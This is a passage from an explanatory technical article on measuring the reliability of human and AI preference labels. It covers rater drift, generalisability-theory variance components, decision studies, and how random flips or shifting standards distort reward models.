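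Drift caused more trouble in medical licensing. In *An Examination of Rater Drift Within a Generalizability Theory Framework*, Harik, Clauser and colleagues (2009) analysed ratings from four components of a clinical skills examination for doctors in the United States to find out how long an estimate of each rater's severity remains useful for correcting scores. Over several months, the corrections could lose much of their value and in some cases became counterproductive.

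A little algebra shows how a correction can do harm. Suppose raters' severities have a variance of V in both January and June, and the correlation between the two months is ρ. Without any correction, severity adds V to the error variance of June's scores. Correcting them with January's severities leaves

error variance = 2V(1 − ρ)

Subtracting each rater's earlier severity from their later ratings leaves an error variance of 2V(1 − ρ), where V is the variance of severity across raters and ρ is the correlation between their severity on the two occasions. This is smaller than V only if ρ is above 0.5. If ρ is 0.9, the correction removes 80% of the error variance from severity, but if ρ is 0.3, it adds 40%. Applying only a fraction ρ of each correction would leave V(1 − ρ²), which is never more than V, but estimating ρ would require retesting the raters.

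*The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020), which covered a national English exam from 2002 to 2014, also found that an individual rater's severity and consistency were difficult to predict from one year to the next. The group became more stable when its members stayed and less stable when newcomers replaced many of them. Labelling projects that recruit a new crowd for each dataset may therefore learn little about the next set of raters from past results.

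The changes were smaller in Finland. Two papers use the same records of a Finnish speaking test from 2009 to 2019, covering 104 raters, 45 rating sessions and 59,899 candidates. In *Communal factors in rater severity and consistency over time*, Neittaanmäki and Lamprianou (2024) found that the raters as a group became somewhat more lenient, and that the lead examiner and whether rating and training were remote or on site could influence the ratings. In *All types of experience are equal, but some are more equal* (2024), the same researchers report that raters became slightly more lenient as they gained experience, and that those who skipped sessions were more likely to be inconsistent. The gaps may not have caused the inconsistency, since less committed raters may skip more sessions, but recalibrating anyone who returns to a project after a break would be sensible.

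The most reassuring result comes from Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019), which covers three administrations, from 2016 to 2018, of a large school testing programme in several American states. The company's researchers measured drift with benchmark responses that experts had already scored. Raters stayed fairly stable in mathematics and became slightly stricter on short English answers. On essays, they became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The researchers estimated that all this drift changed students' final scores by less than one point, on scales with ranges of 432 to 582 points.

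Measurement Incorporated is a test-scoring company, so it has an interest in this result, but the result is compatible with the more worrying ones. Harik and colleagues tested whether a rater's earlier severity estimate still held, while the school study examined how drift on many items combined to affect a student's total score. If ten raters' severities shift independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard deviation of their average shift is only about 0.16. Averaging doesn't reduce a shift shared by the whole group, like the one in Finland.

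Drift therefore matters most when a decision depends on one rater's judgment, when a project relies on old estimates of raters' severity, or when all the raters drift in the same direction. The first case applies to preference data, where a label typically comes from one rater. The company in the school study also used benchmark responses to check its raters against a fixed standard, and a labelling project without such benchmarks should not assume that its raters are as stable.

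### Change within a session

Raters can also change over a few hours. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) looked at people who had sorted small photographs into ten categories, such as cats and trucks. They found nine who passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of a session. Because the researchers selected these people for their declines, the result doesn't show how common such declines are, and some could be due to chance.

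They also cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Specificity, the share of healthy cases the radiologists correctly cleared, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. Fatigue is one explanation, but we can't tell from specificity alone what changed. If the radiologists had become more cautious and called more scans suspicious, they would have cleared fewer healthy women but caught more cancers, which is a change in severity. If they had cleared fewer healthy women and also missed more cancers, they would have become worse at telling healthy scans from unhealthy ones.

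An auditor can test for fatigue in preference labels by shuffling the pairs, so that difficult ones are no more likely to come late in a session, and then placing pairs with one clearly broken response near the start and the end. If raters choose the broken response more often at the end, their accuracy has fallen. An auditor should check this before attributing a difference between weeks to drift, because longer sessions in one week could also cause that difference.

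### Which kinds of drift affect paired comparisons

Most of these studies measured severity, which does no direct harm when one rater compares two responses at the same time. Write q for the quality that the rater sees in a response, β_rt for the rater's severity at that time, and e for random error:

score of A = q_A − β_rt + e_A

score of B = q_B − β_rt + e_B

score of A − score of B = (q_A − q_B) + (e_A − e_B)

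Severity appears in both scores, so it drops out of the difference, like the 10-point shift between sessions in the earlier example.

A rater's severity cancels out in a comparison only if it is the same for both responses. It may not be the same if a developer builds preferences from scores given on different days. It also differs if a rater becomes stricter only about jokes, and so marks down a funny response but not a serious one. Severity also matters if raters can reject both responses as unacceptable, since a stricter rater will do so more often.

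Changed criterion weights don't cancel. Suppose that quality depends on accuracy, with weight w_t, and on friendliness, with weight 1 − w_t. Then

q_A − q_B = w_t × (accuracy of A − accuracy of B) + (1 − w_t) × (friendliness of A − friendliness of B)

If response A is 2 units more accurate than response B, and B is 2 units friendlier, then weights of 0.75 on accuracy and 0.25 on friendliness put A ahead by 1 unit. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters will choose A 73% of the time. If those weights later swap, A falls behind by 1 unit and raters will choose it 27% of the time, although neither response has changed. A reward model trained on labels from both periods would learn a blend of the two standards.

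Position bias doesn't cancel either, because it helps only one of the responses. Suppose being on the left adds 0.5 to a response's score, and A is better than B by 1. Raters will choose A 82% of the time when it is on the left and 62% when it is on the right. The average is 72%, close to the 73% expected without the bias, so randomising the order removes nearly all the effect across a dataset. But if a new model's responses always appear on the left, the bias will make them look better than they are. The bias can also change over time, for example if tired raters start to favour whatever they read last. An auditor can check for this by counting how often raters choose the left-hand response each week.

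A rater who sees smaller differences between responses than before will keep the same preferences but apply them less reliably. If the perceived gap between two responses shrinks from 2 to 1 and the random error stays the same, the rater will choose the better response 73% of the time instead of 88%. Larger random errors have the same effect, so paired choices alone can't show which change has happened.

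The best anchor pairs for preference labels force a trade-off, such as an accurate but blunt answer against a friendly but vague one. If one answer is better on every criterion, raters will usually choose it however they weigh the criteria. Suppose raters choose the accurate answer in 60% of the trade-off pairs in the first week and 50% in the sixth. With 200 independent judgments in each week, the margin of error on the change is about 10 percentage points, so this shift would be barely distinguishable from chance. Repeating the same pairs with the same raters would usually give a more precise estimate.

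### A labelling study with hidden repeats

An auditor can easily miss drift even when looking for it, as one study shows. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude et al., 2026) examined the phrase "rather than" in research papers on language technology. Two of the researchers each labelled 1,000 uses of the phrase as annoying, legitimate or unsure, or marked the text as garbled. The uses came from papers from 2019 and 2026, and the annotators didn't know which year each use came from. They worked in two batches on different days.

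As a measure of drift, each annotator later relabeled 40 early items from each batch without being told that they were repeats. One annotator gave the same label to 61 of the 80 repeats (76%) and the other to 67 (84%). Most of the changes were between "legitimate" and "unsure", and few labels moved into or out of "annoying".

Yet the annotator who repeated 67 labels called 5.6% of the uses from 2026 annoying in the first batch (about 14 of 252) and 10.0% in the second (about 40 of 400). The rate was flat within each batch, so it seems to have jumped between the two. With these sample sizes, the 4.4-point difference has a margin of error of about 4 points, so chance is only a little less plausible than a real change. A different mix of papers is an unlikely explanation, because both batches drew the 2026 uses from the same groups of papers in almost the same proportions.

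The hidden repeats could not have revealed this jump, because each one appeared in the same batch as its original and the annotator's standard seems to have moved between batches. Detecting it would have required repeating some items from the first batch in the second.

The other annotator's rate for 2026 papers barely changed, from 11.5% to 11.6%. But this annotator called none of the 2019 uses annoying in the first batch and four of 100 in the second, and reported that the work had made them notice some uses more readily. In a separate set labelled later, their rate for 2026 papers was 17.9%. That set contained different uses, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but the increase fits Zamaraeva and colleagues' suggestion that the annotator was becoming more sensitive to the phrase.

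Drift of this kind is a bigger problem for the absolute rates than for the study's main comparison, because each batch mixed papers from 2019 and 2026 in random order. An annotator who became easier to annoy would tend to label more uses from both years as annoying. A developer comparing two models can protect the comparison in the same way, by having raters judge both in the same weeks. A project that receives labels in weekly batches can detect sudden changes in raters' standards between batches by having raters relabel a random sample of each week's pairs in later batches.

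## Dividing the error among raters, occasions and items

Careless slips, lasting differences of taste and drifting standards all make preference labels less reliable, but they need different remedies. A second judgment from the same rater helps average out slips, but averaging out personal taste requires judgments from other raters. An auditor therefore needs to know how much of the error comes from each source before paying for extra labels.

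Generalisability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, estimates these amounts from one set of ratings. Bloch and Norman (2012), in *Generalizability theory for the perplexed*, contrast it with classical theory, which puts every kind of error into a single term. A researcher using the classical approach runs one study of repeat agreement and another of agreement between raters, usually with different people, and gets two coefficients that are hard to compare.

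### Seven components of a rating

Suppose several raters judge the same pairs of responses on several occasions, each time scoring how strongly they prefer response A to response B. The theory treats each score as an overall average plus seven independent effects, so the variances of the effects add up to the variance of the scores.

| Component | What it means for preference labels |
|---|---|
| Item | Raters in general favour A more in some pairs than in others |
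| Rater | Some raters favour A more than others do, across all pairs |
| Occasion | All raters favour A more on some days than on others |
| Item by rater | A rater has a lasting view of a particular pair that other raters don't share |
| Item by occasion | All raters see a particular pair differently on one day, perhaps because of a news story |
| Rater by occasion | One rater favours A more than usual on one day, across all pairs |
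| Residual | Slips, and anything else that affects one rater's judgment of one pair on one day |

If the developer wants to learn what raters in general prefer, the item component is the part to measure. It is the variance of the pairs' universe scores, where a pair's universe score is the average it would get from all the raters and occasions the developer wants to generalise to. The true scores in earlier examples were often averages over one rater's repeated judgments instead. Changes in individual raters' severity increase the rater-by-occasion component. Harik and colleagues used this framework to study drift in medical licensing.

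The meaning of the rater component depends on what A stands for. If A is always the new model's response, the component shows that some raters like the new model's style more than others do. If the auditor labels the two responses at random, the component should be close to zero, because raters have no reason to favour responses labelled A.

Position bias can also affect the variance components. If the two responses in a pair appear in the same positions every time, the bias looks like a stable preference between them. Randomising left and right for every judgment moves most of the bias into the residual.

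The method also works for binary labels scored 0 and 1. Bloch and Norman have used it on such data and cite a 1973 proof by Fleiss and Cohen that links kappa to the intraclass correlation.

### Relative and absolute error

Some components change the order of the pairs, while others move every pair's score up or down together. Relative error includes only those that change the order. If n_r raters each judge every pair on the same n_o occasions, and V stands for a variance, then

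relative error = V_item×rater / n_r + V_item×occasion / n_o + V_residual / (n_r × n_o)

absolute error = relative error + V_rater / n_r + V_occasion / n_o + V_rater×occasion / (n_r × n_o)

The generalisability coefficient, G, is a reliability based on relative error:

G = V_item / (V_item + relative error)

Using absolute error in the same formula gives a stricter coefficient. The two coefficients correspond to the consistency and absolute-agreement forms of the intraclass correlation.

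A developer may need to count part of the absolute error even when only the order of the scores matters. If the same raters judge every pair, a rater who leans towards A raises all the scores equally. But in most labelling projects different raters judge different pairs, so one pair may outscore another only because it went to a rater who leans towards A. Bloch and Norman give a similar example, in which a different supervisor rates each student. Suppose the item variance is 0.40, the relative error for a single judgment is 0.60, and raters' general leanings have a variance of 0.20. The reliability of a single score is 0.40 if one rater judges every pair, but 0.40 / 1.20, or 0.33, if a different rater judges each one.

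### A worked decision study

Suppose the item variance component is 0.40, the item-by-rater component is 0.25, the residual is 0.35 and all the others are zero. The total variance is 1, so the correlation between two judgments is the sum of the components they share. Two judgments of a pair by the same rater on different occasions share the item and item-by-rater effects, so they correlate at 0.65. Judgments by two different raters share only the item effect and correlate at 0.40. For binary labels with A and B equally common, these correlations would mean 82.5% repeat agreement and 70% agreement between raters.

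A decision study recalculates G for other numbers of raters and occasions. With three raters judging once each, relative error falls to 0.60 / 3, or 0.20, and G is 0.40 / 0.60, or 0.67. With one rater judging three times, only the residual shrinks, so relative error is 0.25 + 0.35 / 3, or 0.37, and G is 0.52.

| Raters per pair | Each judges once | Each judges twice | Each judges three times |
|---|---|---|---|
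| 1 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

Two raters judging each pair once give a more reliable score than one rater judging it three times, even though they make one fewer judgment. With a single rater, G cannot exceed 0.40 / 0.65, or 0.62, however many times that rater judges each pair. But adding raters would not reduce the error from an item-by-occasion effect if they all worked on the same day. For example, if a news story had temporarily changed everyone's view of a pair, the developer would need judgments from other days.

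The first column of the table also follows from an older result, the Spearman-Brown formula. If one judgment has a reliability of ρ, the average of k judgments has a reliability of

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.40 and k = 3, this is 1.2 / 1.8, or 0.67. The formula assumes that all the error shrinks in proportion to the number of judgments, which is true in the example when each judgment comes from a new rater.

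Using the retest correlation in this formula can mislead an auditor. With ρ at 0.65, three judgments by one rater appear to have a reliability of 0.85, although their G is 0.52. Both figures are correct, but 0.85 is the reliability with which the judgments measure that particular rater's opinion. It is the relevant figure for a chatbot that adapts to one user, because the user's lasting tastes are part of what the developer wants to learn. In generalisability theory, the rater is then a fixed facet, and the item-by-rater variance counts as true variance instead of error. For a model that should reflect raters in general, the rater is a random facet and the relevant figure is 0.52.

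Ghafouri and colleagues propose a simpler way to split the variance in labels. They would estimate "artifact" variance from raters' inconsistencies, and "preference" variance from answers that each rater gives consistently but that differ between raters. In the example, the residual of 0.35 would count as artifact and the item-by-rater component of 0.25 as preference. But a rater's lasting habit of choosing the longer answer would also count as preference, even if the rater would reject it on reflection.

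### Why one label per pair is not enough

In a typical preference dataset, one rater judges each pair once. Such data are enough to estimate the total variance of the labels, but not to divide it into item, item-by-rater and residual components. If the labels are binary and the two responses are randomly named A and B, about half the labels will be A, so the total variance will be about 0.25 whether the raters agree perfectly or choose at random.

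Extra judgments help only if they come from the right combination of raters and occasions. The table uses the variances from the worked example and omits the general effects of raters and occasions.

| Who judges each pair | What the auditor can estimate | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| One rater, once | All the components together | 1.00 |
| Several raters, all on one occasion | Item plus item-by-occasion; item-by-rater plus residual | 0.40; 0.60 |
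| One rater, on two occasions | Item plus item-by-rater; item-by-occasion plus residual | 0.65; 0.35 |
| Two raters, both on the same two occasions | All four components separately | 0.40; 0.25; 0; 0.35 |

A study of agreement between raters cannot separate lasting disagreement from one-off mistakes. Retesting a single rater shows how consistent that rater is, but not whether the consistent judgments reflect personal taste or views that everyone shares.

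### The smallest pilot that separates the components

The smallest design that works has two raters judging the same pairs on the same two occasions. Statisticians call such a design crossed, because every rater meets every pair on every occasion. The auditor can then calculate three covariances between scores for the same pair:

- same rater, different occasions: V_item + V_item×rater
- different raters, same occasion: V_item + V_item×occasion
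- different raters, different occasions: V_item

Subtracting the third covariance from the first gives the item-by-rater component, and subtracting it from the second gives the item-by-occasion component. The residual is the rest of the variance in one rater's scores on one occasion. In the worked example, the three covariances are 0.65, 0.40 and 0.40, so the item-by-rater component is 0.25, the item-by-occasion component is 0 and the residual is 0.35.

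Two pairs of responses, or eight judgments, are the minimum needed to compute the estimates, but the results would be too imprecise to use. If scores are normally distributed and the components are the same as in the example, 50 pairs (200 judgments) give a margin of error of about 0.18 for the item-by-rater component, and 200 pairs (800 judgments) give about 0.09. For comparison, Bloch and Norman describe a reliability study in which three raters each read 50 chest X-rays twice, two weeks apart, for a total of 300 readings.

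The results of a two-rater pilot may depend heavily on who the two raters are. With the same 800 judgments, an auditor could recruit 20 raters, divide them into ten teams of two, and give each team its own 20 pairs, which both members judge separately on two occasions. Each team's judgments form a small crossed study, and the auditor can average the variance components across teams.

Groups of raters who work together may need their own variance component. One study in *Components of Rater Error in a Complex Performance Assessment* (Clauser, Clyman and Swanson, 1999) treated the raters' committee as a separate source of variance, using 15 raters and about 400 medical students. Labelling companies often organise raters into teams under a supervisor. If the members of a team come to share a standard, adding more raters from that team won't average out its effect.

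Small pilots sometimes produce negative variance estimates, which analysts usually set to zero. The component may still exist, but the pilot could not distinguish it from noise. The residual also mixes slips with passing reactions to one pair, which look the same in the data. Separating them would require the same rater to judge the pair twice on the same occasion, and the rater would probably remember the first judgment.

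When a study reports how often annotators agree with themselves and with each other, those figures can give a rough idea of the components. The crowdworkers described earlier, who labelled disputed texts as offensive or not, agreed with themselves 74.4% of the time and with each other 68.3%. If both answers were equally common and occasions had no general effect, about 0.37 of the variance came from the texts, 0.12 from lasting differences between annotators and 0.51 from everything else. Two annotators judging once each would then have a reliability of 0.54, compared with 0.49 for one annotator judging twice. Asking somebody new would have been only slightly better than asking the same person again, because most of the error was inconsistency within each annotator.

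### Repeat ratings by one teacher

New raters had a much larger advantage in a study of medical students. *Examining rater and occasion influences in observational assessments* (Kreiter, Wilson and colleagues, 2016) analysed ratings that clinical teachers gave students at the end of emergency medicine shifts. The study selected 299 students whom at least three teachers had each rated on two or more shifts, and used two ratings from each of three teachers for each student.

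About a quarter of the variance came from differences between students, well over half from the teachers, and just under a fifth from occasions and other error. In the decision study, reliability was 0.49 when three teachers each rated a student once and 0.27 when one teacher rated the student three times. Fifteen ratings by the same teacher would have raised it only to 0.29, below the 0.39 from two teachers rating once each.

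Kreiter and colleagues checked these projections against random samples of the actual ratings. When three teachers rated each student, reliability averaged about 0.48 with one rating per teacher and 0.52 with two, close to the projected 0.49 and 0.52.

Each occasion in this study was a new shift with new patients, so teachers judged a different performance each time. The small effect of occasions is more striking because the students' work must have varied too. But the teachers knew whom they were rating and may have formed an opinion of a student on the first shift and repeated it on the second. Hidden repeats of preference pairs would probably produce a larger residual.

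The large share for teachers may not carry over to preference labels either. Different teachers rated different students, so the analysis could not separate a teacher's general severity from their reaction to a particular student. Severity cancels out in side-by-side comparisons, so if it made up most of the teacher variance, adding raters would help preference labels much less than it helped these scores.

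Few datasets in language research allow error to be divided even partly among raters, occasions and items. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) used one in which four annotators labelled how 500 pairs of sentences were related and explained their labels. Two months later, the same annotators judged whether the labels and explanations made sense, without being told whose they were. Chew and colleagues estimated the variance in these judgments on the log-odds scale, where a difference of 1 is the same as a reward gap of 1 in the Bradley-Terry model. The variance was 1.16 for how readily annotators approved labels in general, 0.94 for differences between sentence pairs, and 0.23 for particular combinations of labeller and judge.

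They took the effect of these combinations as a sign that some annotators understand the task similarly. But in four of the 16 combinations, annotators judged their own work, and people may find their own reasoning convincing. The second round also asked annotators to approve or reject existing labels, which is easier than choosing again, so it doesn't measure repeat agreement as a crossed pilot would.

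### Psychiatrists rating AI responses

Studies in which experts rate AI responses usually have several raters but only one rating occasion. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 responses by four language models to invented mental-health prompts. They used eight five-point scales, after a 90-minute session to agree on how to apply them.

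The intraclass correlation for a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.087, for whether a response made the limits of AI clear, to 0.295, for active listening. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised the range to 0.223 to 0.556, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. By the same formula, a reliability of 0.80 would require about 10 psychiatrists for active listening and 42 for the limits of AI.

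Part of the low reliability came from differences in how strictly the psychiatrists scored. On the limits of AI, the most lenient psychiatrist gave an average score of 3.8 and the strictest gave 2.1. Jafari and colleagues used the absolute-agreement form of the intraclass correlation, which counts this gap as error, so the consistency form would have been higher. Side-by-side comparisons would have removed the gap, but the psychiatrists might still have disagreed about which responses were better. The strictest psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, so on this scale they saw almost no difference between most pairs.

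The researchers also calculated Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, which was −0.203 for this scale. A large difference in severity between raters can make alpha negative even if they don't rank the responses in opposite orders. The intraclass correlation was above zero, which means that on average the psychiatrists' scores rose and fell together slightly. The negative alpha therefore doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that when one psychiatrist scored a response high, the others systematically scored it low.

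Each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so Jafari and colleagues could not separate lasting disagreement from slips, and they acknowledge that they could not measure how consistently a psychiatrist would rate the same response again. They base their claim that the disagreement reflects stable clinical philosophies on 45- to 60-minute interviews held after the ratings. One psychiatrist prioritized avoiding harm, another prioritized whether the response would encourage the person to seek help, and the third prioritized cultural context. The third, who was the strictest, reported giving high marks for the limits of AI only when a response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI.

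That rule explains the 332 scores of 2 well, and a pattern repeated over hundreds of responses can't be a series of slips. The interviews are weaker evidence about how the psychiatrists reacted to individual responses, because people can give a coherent account of choices that were partly haphazard. With all eight scales pooled, differences between responses explained about 27% of the variance in ratings. The interviews can't show how much of the other 73% would recur in a second round. The developer could estimate this by asking the psychiatrists to rate 100 of the responses again a few weeks later, and then decide what to do with the disagreement that persists.

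The psychiatrists also disagreed more about responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, where their scores lay 0.60 points from their average, than about those on attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (0.46 points). Variance components are averages over all the items in a study, so an auditor should estimate them separately for sensitive topics if there are enough pairs.

### Ranking AI models with three annotators

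Developers also use human ratings to rank AI models. The model then replaces the item in the analysis, and the prompts become another source of error. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) re-examined their own benchmark, in which eight language models used emojis to express the emotion of Bangla sentences. Three fluent speakers rated every model on the same 290 sentences, for a total of 6,960 ratings.

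The choice of model explained 0.7% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 22.1% for annotators' general severity and 18.8% for the choice of sentence. The small share for models alone would not rule out ranking them, because each model had 870 ratings and most random error would average out. The more serious problem was that the annotators favoured different models. Sadab and Sakhawat found significant differences between 19 of the 28 pairs of models when they treated the three annotators as the only people whose opinions mattered, but none when they treated them as a sample of Bangla speakers. Dropping one annotator changed the winning model in two of three cases, and Claude 3 Haiku could come first or last depending on whom they dropped.

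The annotators disagreed partly because they differed in how much they favored length. Each extra emoji raised one annotator's score by 0.33 points and another's by 0.09, but had no clear effect on the third's. A variance component shows which combination of factors disagreement comes from, but finding the cause takes a further analysis like this one.

More sentences would not have solved the problem, because the annotators favoured different models, and those differences average out only over more annotators. Sadab and Sakhawat put the reliability of their ranking at 0.336 and estimated that reaching 0.80 would take 27 annotators. Both figures look optimistic. The models' average scores varied less than we would expect by chance from the annotators' conflicting tastes, so the usual estimate of the variance between models is zero, which makes the estimated reliability zero too. The models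 may still differ in quality, but three annotators were too few to detect it.

Differences in severity can make Krippendorff's alpha negative even when two annotators' scores are positively correlated. One pair of annotators in the benchmark had a correlation of 0.17 but an alpha of −0.11, because one of them gave much higher scores overall.

### AI judges and other sources of error

The same analysis applies when some or all of the raters are AI models. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) compared two human and seven AI raters on 120 Chinese texts by 30 students. The human raters were more reliable overall, and combining human and AI scores improved reliability. A comparison with only two human raters and 30 students is weak evidence about human raters in general.

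The wording of a question can also be a source of error. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, used five prompt formats to ask AI models about 15 outcomes, such as being shut down or losing their memory between conversations. Hung excluded three models that gave too many unusable answers. Among the other five, 12.4% of the variance that distinguished one model from another reflected preferences that held across formats, while 87.6% depended on the combination of model, format and outcome. With five formats, the reliability of a model's preferences was 0.348, and raising it to 0.80 would take about 38 formats.

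People may be less sensitive to wording than these models were, but a project that always asks "Which response is better?" can't measure this. An auditor can test the effect of wording in the pilot by asking the same raters about some of the pairs with two different wordings.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three AI judges decide whether each of 141 responses on a safety benchmark was safe. The choice of judge contributed 43.8% of the variance in the benchmark's average score, and disagreement between judges about particular responses added 16.7%. The wording of the judges' instructions contributed less than 0.5% on its own, but the interaction between wording and judge added 12.4%.

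In the decision study, moving from one judge and one wording to three of each cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five wordings and running each judge eight times per wording would cost 120 times as much as the original design but reduce the error by only a further 5%. On a multiple-choice test scored with an answer key instead of a judge, most of the variance came from the choice of questions. Messing therefore recommends a small crossed pilot with the judges and instructions that a developer is considering.

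Messing found that running the same judge again had almost no effect on the precision of the average score. Random variation between runs was large for single responses, and it contributed less than 0.5% to the variance of the average only because the average covered so many judgments. Rerunning the judge would matter more for individual labels, because in a preference dataset with one label per pair, that variation remains in every label.

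## What unstable labels do to a reward model

Raters' random mistakes and a change in their standard can lower repeat agreement by the same amount, but they affect a reward model differently. Random mistakes shrink the differences between rewards, and a developer can largely make up for this by collecting more labels. A changed standard alters which responses earn the higher reward, so collecting more labels under that standard only reinforces the wrong ranking.

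### Spearman's correction for noisy measures

Spearman showed in 1904 that random error makes two measures look less closely related than the things they measure. If the errors are independent, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

*Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability* gives a simulated example in which two tests measure the same thing, with reliabilities of 0.81 and 0.64. Their true scores correlate perfectly, but their observed scores correlate at only 0.72. Unreliable labels can likewise make raters look more different than they are. If two raters' true preferences correlate at 0.90 but each rater's labels have a reliability of 0.50, the labels will correlate at 0.45, and an auditor could mistake random labeling errors for a difference in taste.

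Noise in human ratings also makes a reward model look worse than it is. Suppose a model's scores correlate at 0.80 with a rater's true scores, and the ratings have a reliability of 0.64. The model gives the same response the same score every time, so only the rater adds noise, and the observed correlation is 0.80 × √0.64, or 0.64. Dividing the observed correlation by √0.64 recovers the true 0.80, but only if the reliability estimate is right. If the rater's memory of earlier ratings had inflated that estimate to 0.81, the corrected correlation would be 0.71.

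The formula corrects only for random error. If the rater and the reward model both favour long answers for no good reason, their correlation is already too high, and the correction raises it further.

### Random flips shrink the gaps between rewards

Suppose 90% of raters usually prefer response A to response B, and every label has a flip rate of 20%. A label in favour of A can come from a rater who prefers A and records it correctly (0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72) or from one who prefers B and slips (0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02). So 74% of the labels favour A. In general, if P is the share of raters who usually prefer A and e is the flip rate,

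share of labels for A = P(1 − e) + (1 − P)e = e + (1 − 2e)P

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap is the logarithm of P / (1 − P). The flips therefore reduce the fitted gap from 2.20 to 1.05.

| Raters who usually prefer A | Gap without flips | Labels for A with 20% flips | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79% | 1.35 |

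As long as the flip rate is below 50%, the response that most raters prefer still gets most of the labels, so the ranking stays the same. But flips increase the number of labels needed to find that ranking. For a close pair, a 20% flip rate reduces the preferred response's lead over 50% to 0.6 of its true size, so the developer needs about 1 / 0.6², or 2.8, times as many labels to detect it with the same confidence.

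Large gaps shrink more than small ones. Even if every rater preferred A, only 80% of labels would favor it, so no fitted gap can exceed 1.39. A response that 99% of raters reject therefore looks only a little worse than one that 90% reject. Multiplying every reward by 3.4 would restore the largest gap in the table but make the smallest twice its true size.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, apply another form of the same model to chatbot users who choose between two answers. They write the probability of a label for A as 1/2 + η(P − 1/2), where η is the user's attentiveness. This is the flip formula with η = 1 − 2e, so a flip rate of 20% is an attentiveness of 0.6. They point out that a fully attentive user who prefers one AI model's answers 60% of the time produces the same pattern of labels as a user with an attentiveness of 0.2 when that model's answers are always better. Single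 labels can't distinguish the two cases, so the method needs outside information, such as a few dozen expert judgments of how often each model wins. Repeat judgments could also help, because they separate settled opinions from wavering ones.

### How well a model can predict one person's labels

Inconsistent labels also limit a reward model's measured accuracy, because some of the test labels will depart from what the rater would usually choose. Imagine a perfect predictor that always names the rater's usual choice. For a pair with flip rate e, write d for 1 − 2e, which runs from 0 for pure guessing to 1 for complete consistency. Then

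accuracy of the perfect predictor = 1 − e = (1 + d) / 2

repeat agreement = (1 − e)² + e² = (1 + d²) / 2

Because d is never above 1, d² is never larger than d, so the predictor's accuracy is at least as high as the repeat agreement. And across a set of pairs, the average of d can't exceed the square root of the average of d². If A now stands for the repeat agreement of the whole set, the perfect predictor's accuracy must lie between

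A and (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

With repeat agreement of 68%, the ceiling is between 68% and 80%, which matches the earlier range of 20% to 32% for the average flip rate.

Noisy test labels also make good models look more alike. With a flip rate of 20%, a model that matches the rater's usual choice 90% of the time scores 74%, and one that matches it 80% of the time scores 68%.

This formula gives the limits of 74% and 85% mentioned earlier for the strong preferences in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, which the model predicted with 72.8% accuracy. That range is much too narrow. With only 46 repeats, the 95% interval for agreement runs from about 61% to 87%, which puts the ceiling anywhere from 61% to 93%. The formula also assumes that the first and second labels are equally reliable, but the paper selected these pairs because the first answer was strong. If the first labels matched users' usual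 choices 95% of the time and the second labels 77%, the two would still agree about 74% of the time. A model tested on the first labels, as this one was, could score up to 95%.

The researchers tested the model on people it had not trained on, so it could not have learned all of their tastes, which is another reason to expect lower accuracy. Predictability also varied widely between comparisons, and the model was right 88.8% of the time on the quarter where it was most confident. The result therefore can't show that the model had nearly reached the limit of what anyone could predict.

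The same reasoning can test claims about how noisy a dataset is. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 38.97% of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of human preferences, are noisy. If those errors were random flips, no model could predict more than about 61% of held-out labels. Yet in *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained a small reward model on the original labels that predicted about 67%. Either the estimate is too high or many of the errors follow a pattern that a model can learn.

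### When the raters' standard changes

Suppose raters judge responses by accuracy and tone. At first they give accuracy a weight of 2 and tone a weight of 1, and later they swap the weights. The table shows what a developer would see after collecting equal numbers of labels under each standard.

| Response A compared with response B | Labels for A, early | Labels for A, late | Pooled labels | Fitted gap |
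|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit more accurate, same tone | 88% | 73% | 81% | 1.42 |
| 1 unit better on both | 95% | 95% | 95% | 3.00 |
| 1 unit more accurate, 1 unit worse in tone | 73% | 27% | 50% | 0 |

In the last row, the pooled labels make raters look indifferent, although they had a clear preference in both periods. Collecting more labels only narrows the margin of error around 50%, from 3 points with 1,000 labels to 0.3 with 100,000, so the developer becomes more certain of a figure that describes neither period's standard. If 80% of the labels were early ones, 64% of the total would favour A, and the reward model would prefer A even though current raters prefer B.

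The reward model would still rank the middle row correctly, so its overall accuracy might look fine. Repeat judgments would reveal the problem only if raters judged the same pair both before and after the change. If each rater chose with the probabilities in the last row, raters would repeat their choices 61% of the time within either period, but only 39% from one period to the other.

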